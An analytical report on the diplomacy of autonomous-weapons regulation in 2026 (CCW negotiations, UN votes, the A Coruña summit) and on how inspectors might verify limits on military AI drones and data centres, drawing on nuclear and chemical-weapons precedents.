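The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework whose five protocols contain the rules, such as the ban on blinding lasers. The newest protocol dates from 2003. The convention's 128 parties meet every year and hold a review conference about every five years. To add a protocol on autonomous weapons, they would have to agree first to negotiate one and then to adopt the result.

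The parties took up the subject in 2013 and held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has done most of the work since. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations, made up mostly of diplomats, ministry lawyers and officers, who speak on instructions from their governments. An engineer in a delegation may have to defend a sentence they know makes no technical sense.

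Independent specialists attend as observers, as do the Red Cross, UN researchers from UNIDIR, campaigners, the European Union and states that haven't joined the convention. Observers can normally speak, submit papers and talk informally with delegates, but they have no part in the decision.

Under the consensus rule, any single party can block a decision by objecting. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, the text would have only about a 28% chance of passing (0.99^128). This is a simplification, because real governments don't act independently and small states seldom block anything alone.

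The rule applies to procedure as well as substance. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, describes states refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, blocking observers and insisting that meetings stay informal.

Defenders of the consensus rule point out that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. A modest text that the United States and Russia accept might cover more weapons than a strict one they ignore. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, both Russia and Britain told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the CCW was the best place for this work.

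### How "predictable" entered a draft and left it

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, partly for technical reasons. The law of war requires an attacker to aim at a military target and limit the effects of the attack, and a commander can't do either if nobody can foresee what the weapon will hit.

From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a working draft after each round of talks. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A treaty based on this definition would not cover AI decision-support systems such as Maven.

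At a consultation in January 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing and wanted it restored, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By July, paragraph 39(c) of the chair's draft report included the wording.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC then urged states to keep the paragraph. The ICRC linked it to another paragraph that would prohibit the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also stressed testing in realistic and variable conditions, because nobody could show that a weapon was predictable without such tests.

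The draft called for both predictability and reliability, which are different properties. A drone that always fails to recognise vehicles in snow is predictable, because its users know when it will fail, but it isn't reliable in winter. A drone with a good average record may still surprise its users by failing for no apparent reason.

On the group's last day of negotiations in September, the United States and Russia forced the removal of the words "predictable" and "reliable" behind closed doors, along with a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

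The text kept a weaker version of the idea. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. If a drone mistook a bus for a missile launcher once in every ten attempts, its users could learn this through enough testing and claim to have met that requirement. The deleted wording would also have required them to show that a drone with a 10% error rate was adequately reliable. The law against indiscriminate attacks would still apply, but a reviewer would have less in the text to cite against the drone.

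It is unclear how much of this was due to outsiders. The ICRC had argued the point for five years, and the wording returned to the draft after the January consultation, which included observers. But states wanted it too, and some might have restored it without being asked. The chair's notes from between January and July could show whose request he was answering. The later removal is easier to explain, because the states that objected could block the whole report, while the ICRC could only argue its case in a paper.

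The ICRC was less successful with two other requests. Earlier versions of the rolling text would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would have ruled out targets such as a civilian bus, which becomes a military objective only while it carries troops and may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. The restriction was removed before the July draft. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could safely distinguish fighters from civilians or from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The July draft did not include this ban.

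### The report of September 2026

The group officially adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. The dates differ because the meeting officially kept Friday's date after midnight. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch proposed on Friday, with the report unfinished, to "stop the clock" and have the parties reconvene at 7:30 that evening.

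States agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, the application of the law of war to them, and a requirement for human judgement and control. The report also covered accountability and ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. It recommended that the November review conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next, but it did not recommend negotiating a treaty.

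Turkey added a statement that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. An outside expert would need at least some of these, or the weapon itself, to measure a weapon's reliability.

Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia welcomed the report but still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The two governments disagreed about whether there was anything to negotiate, although both had joined the consensus.

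Meanwhile, more states wanted to negotiate. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that Brazil spoke in September 2025 for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are 55% of the parties, which would have been enough in a forum that decided by majority vote.

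### The Seventh Review Conference

Fifty states, including France and Germany, called on 22 October for a strict mandate. Ireland led the group, which proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The United States proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument.

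The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same morning. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, join the debate, so the parties could not adopt an agenda. Six hours later the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, was still trying to resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP story. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. A journalist who follows the talks had reported the day before that diplomats expected the main dispute to be over the European Union's right to speak (Løvold (2026), *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

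Both explanations are plausible. The delay also served Russia by using up part of a five-day meeting that had to end with a decision on the group's future.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. He works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him.

| When | Wording under discussion |
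|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same proposal with its main terms in brackets, and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
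| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, the majority had already given up a commitment to binding rules. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Thöni later confirmed that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

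Russia was the most determined opponent of the treaty mandate. Reuters, relayed by Khaama Press, also named the United States and Israel as opponents of the mandate, which about 100 countries supported. Diplomats accused Russia of obstructing in bad faith but credited the Americans with looking for a statement everyone could accept (Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage). The same summary lists France and Germany among states that preferred a non-binding agreement. That is hard to reconcile with their support for the October call, unless they changed position during the week or the list is wrong.

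Negotiators drafted behind closed doors on Friday night. On the last day Egypt, which has signed the convention but never ratified it, protested loudly at the exclusion of states that weren't parties. As in September, the observers could put arguments to delegates for months, but they weren't in the room when tired negotiators decided which words to give up.

### Is the new mandate progress?

The mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She also compared the outcome to a glass half full or half empty, because Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal that year (Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer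 robots*, an Associated Press story). The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and called this a missed opportunity.

Nakamitsu was comparing the outcome with another round of open-ended discussion or the end of the process, while the ICRC was comparing it with what it had asked for. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that in August the ICRC's president and Guterres had jointly called the conference the clearest path towards binding rules.

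Earlier mandates help show how far the parties moved. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a United Nations document. In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations). In the 2026 mandate they ask for an instrument. The mandate reuses the verb "elaborate" from 2021, but the group now has to produce a complete text by a deadline.

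A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee finished a binding treaty in 2024. But its mandate named a convention from the start, and the committee could vote if it failed to reach consensus. The autonomous weapons group has neither advantage. On that comparison, campaigners lost more when "protocol" was removed on Friday night than when "negotiate" was removed a few hours later.

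The outcome is a small step forward, and Russia or the United States can still stop the next one. Its one practical use for outside experts is that paragraph 39(c) gives them a text they can ask delegates to restore, because a group that has to write an instrument will need definitions and testing requirements.

### Majority votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions by vote, so opponents can't block one that has enough support. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes again in December. The resolutions are non-binding recommendations. SIPRI notes that since 2023 policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI in general as well as to autonomous weapons. The Assembly now votes on resolutions about both.

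| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Full Assembly, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Military AI | First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI | Full Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | Full Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Vote totals for the general resolution on military AI hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the United States switched from support to opposition. No other state is publicly known to have a larger military AI programme, so losing US support matters more than one vote in 177 suggests. The much narrower resolution on nuclear command got 69% of the votes cast, compared with 94% for the general one. States evidently find it easier to vote for discussing military AI than for a text about weapons that some of them, or their allies, rely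 on.

Belarus, India, Mali and Russia opposed the first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. In October 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China abstained, and a French researcher quoted by AFP described its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". But at the November conference China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to consider one.

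The October resolution called for negotiations, and the ICRC cited the resolution's 163 supporters when it criticised the Geneva outcome a month later. The Assembly could go further and open negotiations itself. It took a similar step in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty that March at a conference that required consensus, so the treaty's supporters put the text to a vote in the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

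After the 2021 review conference, the campaign group UNA-UK compared the CCW deadlock with the origins of the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Russia later told the September meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. Supporters of this position can point out that a treaty agreed in another forum would probably start without the states whose weapons cause the most concern.

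The Assembly's work on military AI has been less ambitious. Its 2025 resolution led to a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026, where government and academic experts addressed the delegates. The United States didn't attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The experts therefore couldn't ask the US government there about its Maven programme.

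### The summit in A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on responsible military AI because many governments wanted somewhere to discuss it without negotiating a treaty. The first was in The Hague in 2023 and the second in Seoul in 2024. The third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was meant to turn the earlier principles into action, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026).

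Only 35 of the 85 countries at the meeting in Spain endorsed its document, *Pathways to Action*. More than 60, including the United States, had endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul (CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). The endorsers in Spain included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

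The document is voluntary, so endorsing it would have bound neither of them. The fall in signatures may be partly due to its content, since governments can accept a general principle of human responsibility more easily than specific measures on testing, risk assessments and chains of command. But American support had also made it easier for allies to sign in 2024, while allies that signed in 2026 had to disagree slightly with the United States.

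Outside experts influenced the text, which incorporated recommendations from the Global Commission's report, according to CIGI. This is clearer evidence of influence than the commission could show for the Seoul Blueprint, although the text reached fewer governments. It does not show that the commission influenced a military AI programme.

The General Assembly's large majorities may not mean that as many states would accept detailed commitments, because a vote there commits a defence ministry to very little. At the summit, 41% of the countries accepted a fairly detailed voluntary text, though the comparison is rough because the summit and the Assembly had different participants.

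### The UN's scientific panel and its civilian mandate

In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual assessment of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Governments receive the assessment at a UN dialogue on AI governance. The panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, and the Geneva delegates had no similar body when they argued about predictability.

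Delegates can still use the panel's work despite the exclusion, because civilian and military AI share much of the same underlying science. If the panel's members find that image recognition fails in unfamiliar conditions, or that busy doctors approve a computer's suggestions without checking them, a diplomat can apply the finding to drones or to targeting staff.

The panel can't take that step itself. Nobody can ask it whether "adequately reliable" has a meaning that engineers could test, or how many trials a weapon would need before its users could say they understand its effects. Large states send specialists who can answer such questions, but they answer in line with their governments' positions. A small delegation may have one diplomat covering several disarmament meetings and no engineer to consult, so it has to rely on the ICRC, campaigners or the large states.

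A common assessment might not have saved the wording in September. As far as anyone outside the room knows, the lack of a definition was not why the United States and Russia objected. But a common assessment would have made it harder to object that the terms were too vague for a legal text. The panel would almost certainly not have obtained secret test results from armed forces, so the main losses are shared definitions and a neutral review of published research.

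Leaving out military matters probably also made the panel easier to create. The Assembly adopted its founding resolution without a vote, and several governments that guard their weapons programmes would have had reason to resist a broader one. States could address military AI separately. The CCW parties could give a group of scientists a technical task, as the Geneva disarmament conference did with the seismologists in 1976, but any one party could block it. The General Assembly could create a military counterpart to the panel by majority vote, but the main military powers might not send it information.

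### Did the landmine ban change armies that rejected it?

If the United States and Russia can block a treaty in Geneva, the treaty's supporters are left hoping that a rule will affect the two countries anyway. They argue, roughly, that once a large majority of states declares a weapon unacceptable, any government that uses it will face consequences, even if it never agreed to the rule. Allies will object, manufacturers will lose customers and legislators will ask awkward questions, and they expect the government to use the weapon less as a result.

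The ban on antipersonnel landmines is the usual example of a treaty negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on mines but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban separately, and they signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

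American conduct gives the argument some support. The United States refused to sign the treaty partly because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. Yet its forces last laid antipersonnel mines on any scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and in the decades after the treaty they are known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 President Obama brought American policy close to the treaty's terms everywhere except Korea, which he would have had little reason to do if the ban had put no pressure on the United States.

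But the timing weakens the claim. Congress stopped American exports of these mines in 1992, five years before 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, so the treaty can't have caused that decision. The campaign against mines may well have influenced Congress, so outsiders could deserve credit. American forces also had other weapons that did much of the same work, and mines could slow down their own troops, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint they would have shown anyway.

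The policy was also easy to reverse. President Trump loosened it in 2020, President Biden tightened it again in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty. The treaty's rule stayed the same throughout, and each policy change followed an election or a change in the war.

Russia is stronger evidence against the argument. Its forces have laid antipersonnel mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Disapproval from most of the world did not stop them, because the mines helped to hold ground and Russia had few friendly relations left to lose. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had accepted the ban but then withdrew from it, and ThePrint linked their withdrawals to the threat from Russia.

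The record suggests that a rule can restrain a state that has not accepted it when the weapon is only moderately useful and the state cares what its allies think. Both conditions held for the United States in peacetime, but neither did for Russia in Ukraine. Most military AI does not meet the condition of being only moderately useful, since commanders want it for the war they are fighting or expect to fight next.

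Campaigners can push for a rule at an earlier stage than they could with landmines. Armies had laid tens of millions of mines by the 1990s, whereas activists told AP in November 2026 that armed drones striking entirely on their own had appeared only in select instances. A rule can have more effect before armies have included a weapon in their plans. Armies already plan to use Harpy and its successors, but most have not yet planned for weapons that hunt people without supervision.

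International forums' rules on military AI are hard to enforce through disapproval because violations can be hard to prove. Deminers could photograph a mine, identify its maker and publish the picture, which made denial difficult. A drone's wreckage may not show whether a person approved its last attack, so a government can break a norm on human control and deny it.

Countries that buy weapons may have more influence than international forums over states reluctant to accept rules on military AI. Suppose 20 countries that buy American drones insist on a log of each attack and a test in bad weather before they pay. The manufacturer might find it cheaper to build one model for everyone than to remove the log from the version it sells to the Pentagon. The American military would then receive a safeguard that its government had refused to accept in Geneva. There is no public record of this happening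 with military AI, and the Pentagon could still order the log switched off. But the 35 governments that endorsed the Spanish summit's document could try adding such requirements to their next contracts without waiting for the expert group to finish in 2028.

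## Whether international inspectors could check military AI

A country that buys drones can ask for their test results before it pays. A rival state has no such hold over the manufacturer and needs some other way to find out whether the drones obey an agreed limit. For nuclear and chemical weapons, states have solved this problem partly by letting inspectors from an international body visit each other's sites. No such body exists for military AI. The case for creating one depends on four premises:

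1. Inspectors would have something definite to check.
2. They could check it without exposing military secrets.
3. States would consent.
4. A state that refused or failed an inspection would pay for it.

Some weapons bans don't need inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) note in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets, although neither ban includes any means of checking compliance. States would be more tempted to cheat on a ban on autonomous weapons, because many armies want them.

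### What nuclear inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can weigh what it is looking for. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University. States declare their plutonium and uranium, and each plant keeps accounts of it. Inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements:

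missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 left. If inspectors find 109.5, the missing half-kilogram may only be a measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore adds other methods, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists as on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images.

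The accounts cover only what a state declares. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared material and found it in order, while Iraq was secretly working to make material for bombs, partly in other buildings at the same site. After this was discovered in 1991, the agency's members drew up a protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

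Software has no weight, and an army can copy a program without anything going missing from an inventory. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart with a detector because their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no measurement of an AI system that experts everywhere would accept as equally conclusive.

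A treaty could avoid this difficulty by limiting something that inspectors can find, such as a vehicle, a control station or a firing command. Gubrud and Altmann think a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be straightforward to verify, since most such vehicles have no room for a crew. A rule that allows remote-controlled weapons and forbids only autonomous firing would be much harder to verify, because an army could make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous by changing its software. But armies are less likely to accept the full ban, because they would have to give up every armed drone they own.

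### Managed access and military secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants with trade secrets to protect and military sites with other secrets. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection must provide access for the sole purpose of settling the suspicion that prompted it, but may protect unrelated sensitive matters. Under this arrangement, called managed access, the host state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to the substances the treaty covers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering them all. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

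Managed access works because a chemist can test for nerve agent without learning how anything else in the building is made. Secrets are harder to protect when inspecting military AI. A state hosting OPCW inspectors may log off its computers, but an inspector of military AI would need to examine the computers. The code that controls when a drone may fire is also kept alongside code that would reveal to an enemy how to jam the drone.

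Governments also have reason to distrust inspectors. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Companies worry about inspections too. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. The treaty still has no verification system.

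Inspectors could protect secrets by using an instrument that reports the answer to one question and records nothing else. Both sides would have to trust the instrument, but the host will suspect that it secretly collects other information, and the inspectors will suspect that the host has tampered with it. This problem remains unsolved even for nuclear weapons, where the equipment is simpler. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors mostly checked that their neutron detectors responded to a known source and did little to detect software tampering, as *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains.

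One possible answer is to let each side build part of the instrument. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device with two security processors, each made by a different bloc, that locks if their outputs disagree. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, though both would have to trust the casing and the part that compares the outputs. The second premise is therefore plausible for a narrow question about a weapon, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for a weapon in service.

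### A right that no state has used

OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared sites. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative and reports that inspectors had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries by June 2014. Any party with suspicions about other sites can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. In the CCW, by contrast, a single objection can block a decision.

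Inspectors have practised challenge inspections, and the OPCW announced the end of a trial in the United States in August 2001. But no state is known to have requested a real one since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting one. The accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has moved the evidence.

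Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile the next year, but President Assad's forces continued to use chemical weapons. After an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The OPCW had visited one of the sites, the Barzah research centre, in 2017 and reported no violations of the convention.

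An inspection might well have failed, because Assad's government hid a lot. Syria declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden munitions only in May 2026, more than a year after Assad fell (Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*). Syria had destroyed 42 of them by the end of August, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

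The states with the largest military AI programmes may never consent. Russia and the United States wouldn't accept even the words "predictable" and "reliable" in September, and Turkey ruled out sharing source code. But governments sometimes change their minds. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections for most of the Cold War, then accepted them in the 1987 missile treaty once it wanted American missiles removed from Europe. States have never used their right to demand an inspection under the chemical treaty, which suggests that routine visits would be more useful for AI than visits that begin with an accusation, if states ever consent to either.

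### Iraq and the cost of refusal

A treaty can provide for penalties, but other governments have to impose them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, responses to a suspected violation range from informal clarification to referral to the UN Security Council (UNIDIR, 2023). The IAEA can also report a state to the Council. Iraq has faced more pressure of this kind than any other country.

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council banned Iraqi oil exports until Iraq complied. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission could go almost anywhere, though Iraq often obstructed them. That September, Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team wouldn't hand over documents about the nuclear programme. By 1998 the inspectors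 had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions.

Checking Iraq's imports helped inspectors expose its biological weapons programme, which it had denied for four years. They learned that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the medium used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Unable to explain this, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents. The next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted putting them into weapons.

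Iraq ended its cooperation in 1998. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days, and none returned until November 2002. By then American forces were gathering in the region, and the Security Council had unanimously given Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. The new UN team, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. It had about 70 missiles destroyed for exceeding the permitted range, but it found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

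Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Blix said his own work would take months more. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. A later American-led search found no stockpiles either.

The inspectors clearly influenced Iraq, which lost weapons it had tried to keep, but they had no comparable influence on the American decision to invade. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, and American officials argued for war partly on the grounds that it must still have them. Its obstruction also made it look guilty, although Saddam later told an American interrogator that he had feared appearing weak to Iran. A missing record from a drone would be similarly hard to interpret, since it might result from an attempt to hide an illegal attack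 or from a broken memory card.

The Security Council could treat Iraq this way because Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto. The United States, Russia and China can each veto any penalty against themselves. In a treaty between such powers, the main penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The threat of withdrawal can deter a government that wants its rival to keep complying, but not one that already wants to leave the treaty.

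A large state can also weaken an inspectorate by not paying its dues, even if it never refuses an inspection. In November 2026 the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget and planned to pause operational activities in December, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, and the remaining €13.6 million made up about two-thirds of the shortfall.

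### A drone that must wait for approval

Suppose a treaty allows armed drones but requires a person to approve each attack. A state declares 1,000 drones, and inspectors have to confirm that none of them can fire without approval.

Inspectors could start by reading the source code and tracing every route to the command that releases the weapon. If each route passes through a check for the operator's approval, that is good evidence that the code they read requires approval. But the state might install a different program, or hide an instruction that skips the check on a certain date or when the radio link fails. Inspectors also cannot predict everything a neural network will do, as JASON warned in 2017. Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and expected states to find the attempt far too intrusive.

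Inspectors could use a cryptographic hash to help check that a drone carries the program they read. A standard formula turns the whole program into a short string of characters, called a hash, which will almost certainly be different if anyone changes a single bit. Inspectors can keep the hash without being able to work out the program from it. But a state could rig a drone to store the approved hash and report it while running a different program, so inspectors would need to read the memory directly or rely on a security chip that both sides trust. A matching hash also wouldn't show that the approved program was safe.

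Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking each attack afterwards. The state would keep a record of what the operator saw, the operator's commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, and could include video of the operator's hands on the controls. A "glass box" with a published design, fitted to the control console, would compute a digital fingerprint of that record and add the time. A second box on the drone would log the moment of firing and receive the console's fingerprint over the radio link.

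Inspectors would collect the fingerprints on regular visits, while the state kept the records themselves. If someone later accused the state of an autonomous attack, it could show inspectors the record for that attack. They would recompute its fingerprint, compare it with the one they held, and check that the approval came before the shot. An altered record wouldn't match, and the state would have to explain any shot with no matching approval.

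Inspectors would audit a random sample of the drones in the hangar to check whether they match the declared version. If the state had altered 50 of its 1,000 drones, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone by examining 57. If it had altered only 10, they would need to examine about 260 for the same chance. Inspectors could also cut a drone's radio link on a test range to see whether it holds fire, although a hidden instruction might not activate there.

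Now suppose the state installs an update that helps the drones recognise vehicles in snow.

| Check | What is still valid after the update | What inspectors have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | The findings on parts that the update didn't touch | Read the changes, and confirm that they don't affect the approval check |
| Fingerprint | Nothing, because even a harmless change produces a new one | Inspect the new version and register its fingerprint |
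| Sealed records | All records of earlier attacks | Confirm that the boxes still detect each approval and each shot |
| Sample audit | Only the finding about the old version | Draw a new sample and repeat the tests |

Inspectors would struggle to keep up with frequent updates. An army at war may change its drone software every few weeks and won't want to wait for foreign approval. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can take up to five days after notice of a challenge inspection to let inspectors into the site. That would be far too slow for drone software, because a technician could put the approved program back on a drone in minutes.

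Software updates affect sealed records least, because the records cover what happened in an attack and not what the software might do. Their main weakness is that they do not show whether the person who pressed the button had time to think. A state could also keep unregistered drones without boxes, and a drone that destroys itself on its target destroys its box too, so it would have to transmit its log before impact.

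The treaty would also have to define what counts as human approval. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a person to choose each target and start each attack. A newer proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would register autonomous weapons and link each of the system's decisions to the officer who approved the mission plan. It could also require both a commander and a legal officer to agree before certain kinds of attack. If an officer approved a plan in the morning and the drone chose a truck in the afternoon, inspectors could fully verify the record and still disagree about whether a human had approved the attack.

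### Data centres are easier to inspect than drones

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements deals with the large data centres where companies train and run advanced models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could set up the whistleblower schemes and interviews fairly soon, but the technical methods need much more research before they can withstand a state determined to cheat.

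*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data passing between a data centre and the outside world. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that on-site inspectors can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

All this depends on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that two included no way to look for hidden facilities. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous systems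 came to need fewer chips, the search for hidden facilities would become unmanageable before other checks did.

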